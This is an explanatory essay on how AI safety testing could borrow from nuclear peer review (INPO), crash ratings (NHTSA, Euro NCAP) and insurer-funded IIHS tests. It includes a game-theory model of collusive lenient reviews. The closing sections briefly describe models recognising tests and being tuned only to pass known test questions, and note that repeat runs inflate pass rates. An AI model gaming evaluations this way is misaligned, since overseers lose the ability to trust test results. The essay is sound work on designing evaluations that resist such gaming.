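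Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. The labs disagree about how much of a problem this is. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let competitors hold safety discussions. Claims Journal reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's work with Anthropic and Google did not need one.

They may have different activities in mind. An agreement to report dangerous faults is fairly easy to defend, because each company still decides for itself what to sell and when. An agreement that no company releases a model until its competitors are satisfied looks much more like a cartel, especially if the members apply it to a newcomer. Amodei's essay was about slowing development, which carries a greater risk of looking like a cartel than testing does.

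Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption that would let US AI labs share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The last of these is hard to reconcile with Musk's plan, which would include Chinese companies among the reviewers. An exemption would be even harder to obtain in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers only sustainability.

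### A two-lab example

Even if the legal questions were settled, the labs' incentives could still make the reports worthless. Suppose two labs review each other's models, and each can write a harsh or a lenient report. A harsh report lowers the reviewed lab's payoff by 3, through lost sales and delay, and raises the reviewer's by 1, because some customers switch to it. A lenient report changes neither payoff. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever a harsh report helps the reviewer and hurts the reviewed lab more.

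| | Lab B is harsh | Lab B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is harsh** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: +1, B: −3 |
| **Lab A is lenient** | A: −3, B: +1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If the labs review each other only once, they face the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Each lab does better by being harsh, whatever the other does. Lab A gets −2 instead of −3 if B is harsh, and +1 instead of 0 if B is lenient. Both therefore write harsh reports and end at −2, although both would have ended at 0 if they had been lenient.

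However, labs release models repeatedly, so they can reach an understanding to review each other leniently. Suppose each lab is lenient as long as the other is, and harsh forever after a breach. Let d be the value a lab places now on 1 unit in the next round, with d below 1 if the lab cares less about the future. A lab that breaks the understanding gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Valued now, those losses total 2(d + d² + d³ + …) = 2d/(1 − d). The lab has no net gain from a breach if this total is at least 1, which is true when d is at least a third.

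A third is a low threshold, and a company that releases several models a year and expects to be in business next year should easily meet it. Two labs that test each other regularly could therefore well become lenient with each other without discussing it. Ehsan raises a similar worry that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer.

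Both labs condemn each other's models in the single round and approve them in the repeated version, whether or not the models have any faults.

### What reproducible evidence changes

Suppose instead that a harsh report counts only if the tester supplies the prompts, settings and transcripts, and somebody else can rerun the test. A tester that invents a fault now risks exposure. If it gains 1 when it isn't exposed, loses 3 in reputation when it is, and is exposed with probability q, its expected gain from inventing a fault is (1 − q) − 3q, or 1 − 4q. Inventing a fault therefore leaves the tester worse off on average when the chance of exposure is above a quarter.

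Leniency is harder to prevent, because outsiders have nothing to rerun when a tester reports no faults. But the evidence requirement weakens the threat of retaliation that keeps both labs silent, since a lab can no longer retaliate with invented faults. If each model has a real fault in a fraction f of rounds, a lab that reports its rival's fault gains 1 now. From then on, both labs report whatever real faults they find, and each loses an average of 3f and gains f per round. Silence now holds only if d is at least 1/(1 + 2f). If every model has a fault, the threshold is still a third, but if only one model in four does, it rises to two-thirds. Labs with unsafe models therefore have the most to gain from keeping quiet about each other's faults.

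A more direct remedy would be to set the tests in advance and require the tester to publish every result. The tester could then hide a fault only by testing badly, for example by giving the model too little time or poor tools, and a second tester could check for that.

Before release, only the invited reviewers have the model, so no one else can rerun their tests. Labs also can't publish a transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent. To check the reviewers' findings, a third lab or a government institute would need access to the same version of the model and to the sensitive transcripts. Musk's plan would work better with this extra check, but it would no longer be purely a matter for the labs.

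### Peer review in the US nuclear industry

American nuclear operators have reviewed each other's plants for more than four decades. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect plants.

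About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of its permanent staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews work, compares what it sees with INPO's written standards, and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

The public doesn't see the grades or the reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can read the reports but does not publish them. When a campaign group sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on safety incidents, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. The argument for secrecy is that plant staff speak more openly to colleagues when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether INPO is too lenient, and a similar scheme for AI would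 not help a hospital choose between two models.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of INPO's early years, describes annual meetings at which INPO showed the chief executives the grades of one another's plants. A poor grade also costs money. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

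Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator's backing. Musk also wants government as a last resort. But the NRC had its own inspectors and the legal power to close a plant, and no US agency has comparable power over an AI model.

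In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience and better training simulators. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both visited the plant for years without catching it.

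### Competition for customers

For INPO's first two decades, most American utilities were regulated monopolies in their own territories, so a utility in Georgia won no customers by giving a plant in Ohio a poor rating. If the labs in the two-lab example didn't compete for customers either, the gain from a harsh report would fall from 1 to about 0, and the tester would have little reason to exaggerate.

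The utilities also had good reason to want each other's faults fixed. An accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners also share the cost of a large accident at any one reactor, and each could now owe more than $150 million per reactor it owns. AI labs have some of the first incentive, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, but they have nothing like the utilities' shared liability.

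Part of the nuclear industry did become competitive from the late 1990s, when some states opened their electricity markets and many utilities sold their reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed under the old system and found no sign that safety had worsened, and on some measures it had improved. So peer review can evidently survive some competition, at least when there is also a strong regulator.

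But this was a mild form of competition, because a bad grade still didn't send customers to the reviewer's company. Electricity is the same whichever plant makes it, and buyers never saw INPO's grades. A published report that Claude or ChatGPT was unsafe could send customers to a rival within days. When the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, it thought oil companies might be more reluctant than nuclear operators to reveal proprietary information to competitors, and AI labs have at least as much to protect.

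INPO's staffing would be easier to copy than its secrecy or its members' shared interests. Engineers on loan from other utilities supply current expertise, but INPO leads the team and decides the grade. AI labs could similarly lend researchers to a common tester, which would not assign anyone to a model that competes directly with their employer's next release. The tester would get much of the skill that makes rivals attractive as reviewers, without letting any lab grade a competitor's model.

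## Government-backed crash ratings: the US and European programmes

INPO keeps its grades from the public, whereas car crash-test programmes publish theirs so buyers can compare models. Two of the best known have government backing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, set up the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978. Euro NCAP, an association whose members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in 1997.

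### How carmakers came to advertise their stars

A 1972 law authorised NHTSA to tell buyers how well different cars protect their occupants. The resulting programme crashed cars at 35 mph, which involves 36% more energy than the 30 mph frontal crash used in federal safety standards. It set no pass mark, so manufacturers could keep selling cars that did badly. NHTSA announced the first results in spring 1979 at a press conference that compared American and Japanese cars of similar classes. According to a first-hand account published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, the Japanese cars had done poorly, and Japanese car officials came with statements about how they were upgrading them.

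Some in the industry complained that the voluntary test had become "the de facto regulation", according to *Highway Safety* (1995), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. A car that met the federal injury limits at 30 mph could still look unsafe if it exceeded them at 35.

European carmakers objected more loudly. Euro NCAP began with seven superminis, and the Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars out of a possible four. The AA, a British motoring organisation, writes in *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) that the Rover 100 got one star and went off sale a few months later. It adds that manufacturers said cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that no car could ever earn four stars. Five months later Volvo's S40 earned four, the only one of 13 family cars to do so, according to Euro NCAP (1997).

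Volvo now had a better score than its rivals, which gave them a reason to catch up. When Euro NCAP added a test in which the car hits a pole sideways, Volvo paid for one to show what the S70's head-protecting airbag could do, and the car went from three stars to four. The Renault Laguna became the first five-star car in 2001. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since its start, says in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that manufacturers then began to compete for five stars. The European Commission notes that the Renault Modus met the five-star requirements in 2004, though some people had still thought them too severe for a supermini.

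Carmakers now use their star ratings in advertisements, and Euro NCAP has rules about how they do it. In the United States, a rule that NHTSA issued at Congress's direction requires cars built since September 2007 to show their stars on the window sticker.

### From a crash to a star rating

The arithmetic of the method NHTSA introduced in 1993 is simple enough to follow step by step, though the agency has since replaced the method. NHTSA chose about 30 models a year, mostly new or redesigned, and bought one of each from a dealer. A laboratory then ran each car head-on into a rigid barrier at 35 mph, with two belted dummies the size of an average man in the front seats.

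Sensors measured the forces on each dummy's head, chest and thighs. The head reading, called the head injury criterion (HIC), is the head's average acceleration over a short interval, raised to the power 2.5 and multiplied by the length of the interval in seconds. An average of 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity) over 36 milliseconds gives 60^2.5 × 0.036, or about 1,000, which was the federal limit. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the HIC by more than five, so hard blows count for much more than gentle ones.

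NHTSA had previously published these raw readings, which critics said left buyers confused. The 1993 method turned the head and chest readings into estimated chances of a serious injury:

P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest acceleration in g))

P(either) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

The last line treats the two injuries as independent and subtracts the overlap so it is not counted twice. A combined risk of up to 10% earned five stars, up to 20% four, up to 35% three, up to 45% two, and anything higher one. The thigh reading did not count toward the rating.

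Here are two invented cars:

| | HIC | Chest | Head risk | Chest risk | Combined risk | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 900 | 30 g | 13.5% | 3.0% | 16.1% | 4 |
| Car B | 400 | 55 g | 2.6% | 15.0% | 17.2% | 4 |

Car A and Car B both get four stars, but Car A protects the chest well and the head rather badly, while Car B does the reverse. An older driver with brittle ribs might well prefer Car A, but couldn't tell from the stars which car protects the chest better. The rating also covered only frontal crashes, which GAO put at slightly more than half of all crashes that cause injuries.

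NHTSA later added side and rollover ratings and an overall score. Since model year 2011, it has based the stars on each car's risk of injury relative to a baseline. It also publishes a calculator with its test readings every year, according to its *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2014), so anyone who disagrees with the weighting can work out a different score.

Euro NCAP limits how far a car's strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. The *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. To get five stars, a car must reach the five-star threshold in every stage. Up to five surplus points can be moved to a neighbouring stage, but only among the first three. If any important body region of a dummy is rated red, the worst colour, the car can't get more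 than four stars, however many points it has.

### Sponsored tests at Euro NCAP

The federal government pays for NHTSA's crash tests, though the agency takes some results from manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008), the agency asked in 2007 for comments on letting manufacturers run the tests and publish their own star ratings, which would have covered more cars sooner. NHTSA began publishing pedestrian ratings in 2026. A model's page can show pass, fail or "not submitted" for these, so a buyer can see when a result is missing.

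Euro NCAP relies on carmakers much more openly. A member organisation, a manufacturer or a third party can nominate a car, and whoever does so pays for the tests and for publishing the result. When a manufacturer nominates its own car, the company under test pays the tester, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Much of Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) deals with the resulting conflict of interest.

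Euro NCAP tests a car's best-selling variant, so the sponsor can't choose a more flattering one. The basic rating counts only safety equipment that comes as standard across the range, and equipment that requires a paid subscription earns no credit. A manufacturer can pay for a second rating that shows the benefit of an optional safety pack, but it must commit to fitting the pack to at least half the cars it sells, and it can't advertise the better rating alone.

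Euro NCAP picks the cars it tests at random from normal production. If inspectors find a prototype part, the manufacturer has to pay for a new test. For the manufacturer's next two models, Euro NCAP will also take cars from dealers' stock or the factory instead of choosing from a list of 20 vehicle identification numbers, and it will wait until at least a month after the first customers get theirs. If the manufacturer refuses to pay for the new test, Euro NCAP will publish the fact that it found prototype parts.

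The sponsor usually picks the laboratory, but the same laboratory may not test a make's cars more than three times in a row. Manufacturers' staff may check how the laboratory has set up their car. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection OEM Data* (2026) allows the programme to ban individuals who cause an incident from later tests.

A manufacturer can have a car retested after an unexpectedly bad result, but it must find the cause, change its production line and fix the cars it has already sold, recalling them if necessary. This seems an excellent rule, because the better score then applies to cars people already own.

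The weakest point is that a sponsor can withdraw from a formal agreement by paying the costs so far, even though the previous sentence of the protocol bars it from cancelling. A manufacturer that expected a poor score might find this cheap. But if a model has no rating six months after the first cars are registered, a member can take over the sponsorship and test it. This rule would have little effect if no members were willing to spend their own money.

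### Why ratings don't compare small cars with large ones

When a car hits a rigid barrier, its structure has to absorb only the car's own kinetic energy. A heavy car has more of this energy than a light one, so it needs a stronger structure to get the same score. The test is roughly equivalent to a crash between two identical cars.

In a real collision between cars of different weights, the lighter one does worse. Suppose two cars meet head-on at 35 mph each and lock together. By conservation of momentum, the first car's speed changes by 70 × m₂/(m₁ + m₂) mph, where m₁ is its own mass and m₂ is the other car's. If the cars weigh 2,500 and 3,500 pounds, the lighter one changes speed by about 41 mph and the heavier one by about 29 mph, even though both could have earned five stars in a 35 mph test.

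NHTSA therefore used to warn readers to compare only vehicles within 500 pounds of each other, and it still limited comparisons to vehicles of similar weight when it introduced star ratings. Euro NCAP also compares cars within classes, such as superminis or large family cars, according to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. A buyer who treats five stars as an absolute measure of safety could easily choose the more dangerous of two cars.

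### Whether stars predict deaths on the road

A car's overall death rate is a poor measure of how well it protects people in a crash. Among mid-1980s models, deaths per registered car were almost nine times as high in the Chevrolet Corvette as in the Volvo 740/760, mainly because of who drove Corvettes and how. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Because both cars are in the same crash, it hardly matters which driver was reckless beforehand.

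Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars matched models that the agency had tested. He first estimated the expected number of driver deaths for each car, given the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes. For collisions between 3,000-pound cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by 50-year-old women, his formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men.

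He then looked for a difference in driver deaths that the test scores could explain. In 125 of the collisions, one car had a chest reading above 56 g in the test and the other did not. In the cars with the worse reading, 80 drivers died, compared with 68.2 expected. In the other cars, 74 died, compared with 77.6 expected. The relative risk is (74/77.6) ÷ (80/68.2), or about 0.81, so drivers of the better-scoring cars had a 19% lower risk of death.

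Kahane tried several ways of dividing good scores from poor ones and concluded that a good score was associated with about a 15–25% lower risk. A weighted score combining all the readings gave 26%, but that figure is probably too high because he chose the weights to fit these same crashes. Cars became safer as their scores improved, but he was cautious about crediting the ratings because new federal rules on airbags and automatic belts were pushing manufacturers in the same direction.

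The main limitation is at the top of the scale. Kahane could tell poor cars from acceptable ones, but he found no significant difference in deaths between cars with excellent scores and cars with average ones. GAO found a similar pattern when it divided the tested models into five equal groups by score and compared their death rates in frontal crashes. The worst group had a significantly higher rate, but the other four did not differ significantly from each other, even though their average injury risks in the test ranged from 9% to 31%, equivalent to ratings from five stars down to three. Real differences may have been too small to detect with the data available, but a buyer choosing between four stars and five had little evidence that the five-star car was safer.

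GAO also doubted that a second crash would give the same score, since NHTSA normally crashed only one car of each model. When the agency crashed 12 Chevrolet Citations built one after another, the head-injury readings varied widely. GAO then compared NHTSA's results with manufacturers' results from the same test and found that only about half of the pairs would have received the same number of stars, while 8% would have differed by two stars or more.

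In 2002, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared Euro NCAP ratings with injuries in two-car crashes in Sweden, and Anders Kullgren joined them for a larger study in 2010. They counted the crashes in which both drivers were hurt (a), only the driver of the car under study was hurt (b), or only the other driver was hurt (c). The relative risk is (a + b)/(a + c). With invented counts of 20, 40 and 50, the relative risk would be 60/70, which is 14% lower than the risk in the other cars. Both studies found that cars with more stars had lower risks of serious and fatal injury. The estimates for deaths are the least certain, because deaths are rare.

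Lie and Tingvall worked for Sweden's road administration, a member of Euro NCAP, and Kahane worked for the agency whose test he was judging. These ties don't make their results wrong, and Kahane published his caveats prominently. But the most sceptical assessment came from GAO, which had no stake in the star ratings.

### When nearly every car gets top marks

Carmakers responded to the American test by designing for it. Fewer than 30% of the model year 1979 cars that NHTSA tested would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash. By model year 2007, 98% did. Drivers were better protected, but the rating now did little to help buyers choose between cars.

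NHTSA responded by making high ratings harder to earn. It introduced new dummies, counted more kinds of injury and added a side crash into a pole, but the scores clustered together again. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019) criticized the ratings for "starflation", and the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called five stars "a mere participation trophy".

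The delay that annoyed the League came in September 2025, when NHTSA postponed for a year its plan to add several crash-avoidance features and a pedestrian test for model year 2026. It did so at the request of a trade group representing nearly all the major carmakers. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the group had complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures. The objection was fair, because carmakers can't design for a test without knowing what it is. But in August 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its updated crash-protection and overall ratings by another two years, as PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) reports. The same proposal would drop a side-airbag test whose results are hard to reproduce and show no correlation with real injuries.

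NHTSA published its first pedestrian safety test results on 18 September 2026. According to *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria. NHTSA took most of its test method from Euro NCAP, which has published pedestrian ratings since 1997.

Euro NCAP has moved faster. Its 2026 protocols are the largest revision since it introduced a single overall rating in 2009, and Euro NCAP (2025) says it will now update them every three years. It also announces increases in advance. A car needs 60 points for safe driving to get five stars in 2026, 70 in 2027 and 80 from 2028, so what a star rating means depends on its year. For example, a hypothetical car with 62 points for safe driving, 75 for crash avoidance, 85 for crash protection and 72 for post-crash safety would get four stars in 2026, because its post-crash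 score is too low for five. A new model with the same scores would get three in 2028, because 62 points for safe driving would no longer be enough for four.

### What carries over to AI

Euro NCAP's rules for obtaining test cars would suit AI well. A tester could test the version of a model that most customers get, count only its default safeguards, and check after release that customers are getting the version it tested. As under Euro NCAP's retest rule, a lab could improve its score by fixing a fault, provided it also fixed the model its customers were already using.

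Publishing the test in advance is riskier for AI than for cars. If a carmaker adds an airbag to pass a crash test, the airbag will also work in similar crashes, but a lab that trains a model on known test questions may teach it only those questions. Carmakers can cheat too. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But somebody had to write that software on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise a test without anyone at the lab intending it.

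Any laboratory with a barrier and dummies can repeat a crash test. When NHTSA compared American cars with Japanese ones in 1979, a Japanese company that suspected favouritism could have run the same crash itself. A foreign developer can't check an AI test this way if the test depends on secret questions about weapons. But an AI tester can ask a model the same question hundreds of times and report how much the answers vary, whereas NHTSA usually ran only one crash because each one destroyed a car.

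AI test results go out of date much faster than crash ratings, though. A car's software can change after sale, and Euro NCAP now publishes the version it tested, but the steel and seat belts stay the same. An AI developer can replace a model or loosen its filters overnight for every customer at once. An AI rating would have to name the exact version and lapse when the developer changed it. Euro NCAP's three-year cycle would be far too slow for companies that release several models a year, and even the six months it allows for a sponsored rating could outlast a model's time on the market.

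It would also be hard to find out whether AI ratings predict real harm. Kahane could use a national record of every fatal crash, and head-on collisions let him compare two cars in the same accident. The nearest AI equivalent of a head-on collision might be an attacker trying the same request on several companies' models. The evidence would be in each company's private logs, and someone with access to all of them would have to combine it.

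## Crash tests paid for by insurers

American car buyers can consult the government's star ratings for crash safety or those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit. The IIHS tests cars at its centre in Virginia and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It is funded by car insurers, which have to pay when people crash.

### What insurers get for their money

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 to support other people's work on road safety. A decade later its governors voted to make it a research organisation, and it began publishing crash ratings in 1995, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. More than 100 insurers now belong, and together they write 94% of private car liability premiums in the United States. Each pays a share of the annual budget in proportion to its premiums, with a minimum set by the institute's board, according to IIHS's *Membership*.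 The board includes insurance executives.

Insurers gain from safer cars because they pay fewer and smaller claims. Competition should eventually pass much of the saving on to drivers, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that lower premiums also bring in customers.

No single insurer gains enough to justify paying for the tests alone, because safer cars also reduce its competitors' claims. Suppose a test costs $10 million and saves the whole industry $50 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market saves $5 million, so it would lose money by funding the test alone. If all insurers pay in proportion to their premiums, the same company pays $1 million and still saves $5 million.

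The insurers also supply claims data. An affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects it from companies with over 85% of the market and publishes losses by make and model, so the testers can see how cars fare on the road.

An insurer's losses differ from the public's, though. A liability insurer pays no more than the policy limit, which is usually far below the $13.7 million value the US Department of Transportation put on preventing one death in 2024. Insurers also pay for many sprained necks, the injury Americans report most often in car insurance claims. IIHS rated head restraints from 1995 to 2022 and issued a protocol for a new whiplash test in December 2025. Drivers benefit from that work too, but someone trying only to prevent deaths might have spent the money elsewhere.

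The interests of insurers and drivers clash more directly over disputed claims. IIHS ran low-speed bumper tests until 2010, and it still offers member insurers the photographs and repair estimates from those tests. It recommends using these to check claims where the injuries seem too serious for the damage to the car. An insurer could use the same evidence against a driver whose injury is real.

### The small overlap test of 2012

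The first crash test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) sends a car at 40 mph into a crushable barrier that covers 40% of the car's width. When the test began, about half of the cars were rated marginal or poor. By 2012 good ratings were routine, but people were still dying in frontal crashes in good-rated cars, and IIHS investigated how those deaths happened.

In many of the crashes, only the front corner of the car hit something, such as a tree, a pole or an oncoming vehicle. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that these small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats. A car's main crush zone lies in the middle half of its front end. If the impact misses it, the force goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet, and the wheel may end up in the footwell.

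IIHS therefore designed a test in which a rigid barrier strikes only the outer 25% of the front end, on the driver's side, again at 40 mph. It first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good. The Infiniti G was acceptable, four others were marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models were poor, according to Claims Journal (2012). Expensive cars from companies with strong engineering departments had done badly in a common kind of crash that nobody had been rating.

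Carmakers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. They most often strengthened the compartment around the driver, sometimes with a different metal or a few extra millimetres of thickness.

### The side that IIHS had not tested

In 2016 IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings in the new test and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings they would have earned:

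| Small SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened. The Rogue's door pillar tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that both SUVs were built differently on the left and right. But the Forester and CX-5 looked the same on both sides and still did much worse on the passenger's side, so an inspection would have missed the problem in those two.

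Not every gap in the table shows that a carmaker neglected passengers. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could have been normal variation between crashes.

This is a clear case of designing to the test, and it is more forgivable than cheating. The driver was safer, and every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw "good" could not tell that the rating covered only the driver's seat.

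The engineers also ran the older 40% overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and CR-V, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the research, explained that countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a company selling the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. By contrast, only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that the first midsize cars it rated had no serious structural weaknesses on that side. Most new vehicles now earn a good rating.

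An AI tester could look for the same problem by running an unscored variant of each published test. For example, if a model refuses dangerous requests typed into a chat window, the tester could put similar requests in a document that the model reads while doing another job. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the developer had fixed only what the test measured. Narrow fixes would also be less worthwhile if several testers used different versions of a test, as they were for the older crash test because some countries drive on the left and others on the right.

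### Ratings and driver deaths

IIHS researchers have repeatedly checked whether good ratings go with fewer deaths. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) studied the original 40% offset test using crashes between similar vehicles, one rated good and the other poor. In head-on crashes, the driver of the vehicle rated good had 74% lower odds of dying, though the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes, the odds were 34% lower, which was not statistically significant. IIHS now cites a later analysis of 14 years of data, which found a 46% lower risk in head-on crashes.

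The evidence for the side test, which IIHS introduced in 2003, is stronger. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) included only vehicles with side airbags, so differences between ratings couldn't simply reflect whether a car had them. It used about ten years of crash data and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. For every 100 drivers who would have died in left-side crashes in vehicles rated poor, about 51 would have died in marginal ones, 36 in acceptable ones and 30 in good ones, so most of the reduction was between poor and marginal.

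The differences are much smaller for the small overlap test. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported crashes and made similar adjustments. Compared with vehicles rated poor, the risk of death in a frontal crash was 12% lower in those rated good and 11% lower in those rated acceptable. The 5% difference for vehicles rated marginal was not significant. The figures are low partly because the study covered all frontal crashes, while the test represents only some of them.

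IIHS has also estimated how many lives its tests have saved. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, put the total at 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. For each year and test, they took the number of deaths (F), the reduction in the death rate that goes with a good rating (E), and the share of rated vehicles with a good rating at the start (G₀) and in that year (G):

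Lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating cuts the death rate by 20%, and the share of vehicles with that rating has risen from 10% to 60%. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.88, or about 114 lives saved.

I'd treat the total with caution. The formula assumes that the share of good vehicles would never have risen without the tests, but carmakers would surely have made some of these improvements anyway. The researchers reduced the problem by comparing vehicles with similar safety equipment, but didn't adjust for driver age or vehicle weight. They also left out unrated vehicles, which may have improved because of the tests. The passenger-side test accounts for only 185 of the lives saved so far.

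They value the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers have contributed. But most of that benefit went to the people who survived, so the ratio doesn't measure the insurers' return. All the researchers on these studies worked for IIHS, and Lund was its president.

### How IIHS checks carmakers' own tests

IIHS buys the cars it crashes from dealers. If a carmaker asks for a test outside the regular schedule, the carmaker reimburses IIHS for the car. IIHS can't crash every new model promptly, so it lets carmakers run some tests themselves and submit the evidence.

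IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) sets out the arrangement, which IIHS revised in August 2025. For a crash test, the manufacturer had to send video, photographs, measurements of how far the structure had moved, and all the readings from the dummy's sensors. The car had to be representative of normal production. IIHS checked the evidence and decided the rating.

The 2024 policy let companies submit more of their own test results as they built up a record. If a company redesigned a model that IIHS had already rated, it could submit its own results for most tests. For a completely new model, an established company had to leave the driver-side small overlap test to IIHS. A newcomer could submit only the passenger-side test, and only after the car had earned a good rating on the driver's side in the IIHS laboratory. IIHS accepted no company results for headlights or for its updated 40%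 test, which adds a dummy in the back seat.

This approach would suit AI labs, which already run far more tests than any outside body could repeat. A tester could check the labs' test transcripts and settings, run the most important tests itself, and trust new developers less until they had a track record.

An AI tester would need to change two features of IIHS's approach. IIHS destroyed the detailed data after settling the rating, so nobody else could check its decision later. The policy also didn't require a company to report earlier attempts at the same test. That gap would matter more for AI, because repeat runs are cheap, so an AI tester would have to see every run. A model with a 30% chance of passing a test on any one run has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five runs (1 − 0.7⁵).

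### AI insurance in 2026

Car insurers pay for crash tests because they know they will pay for crashes. Few insurers are in that position with AI, and an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk won't pay to test for it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI.

Insurers that have noticed their AI risk are often excluding it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced a form that lets insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general business liability policies (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups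 Rush In* reports that regulators granted more than 80% of the requests.

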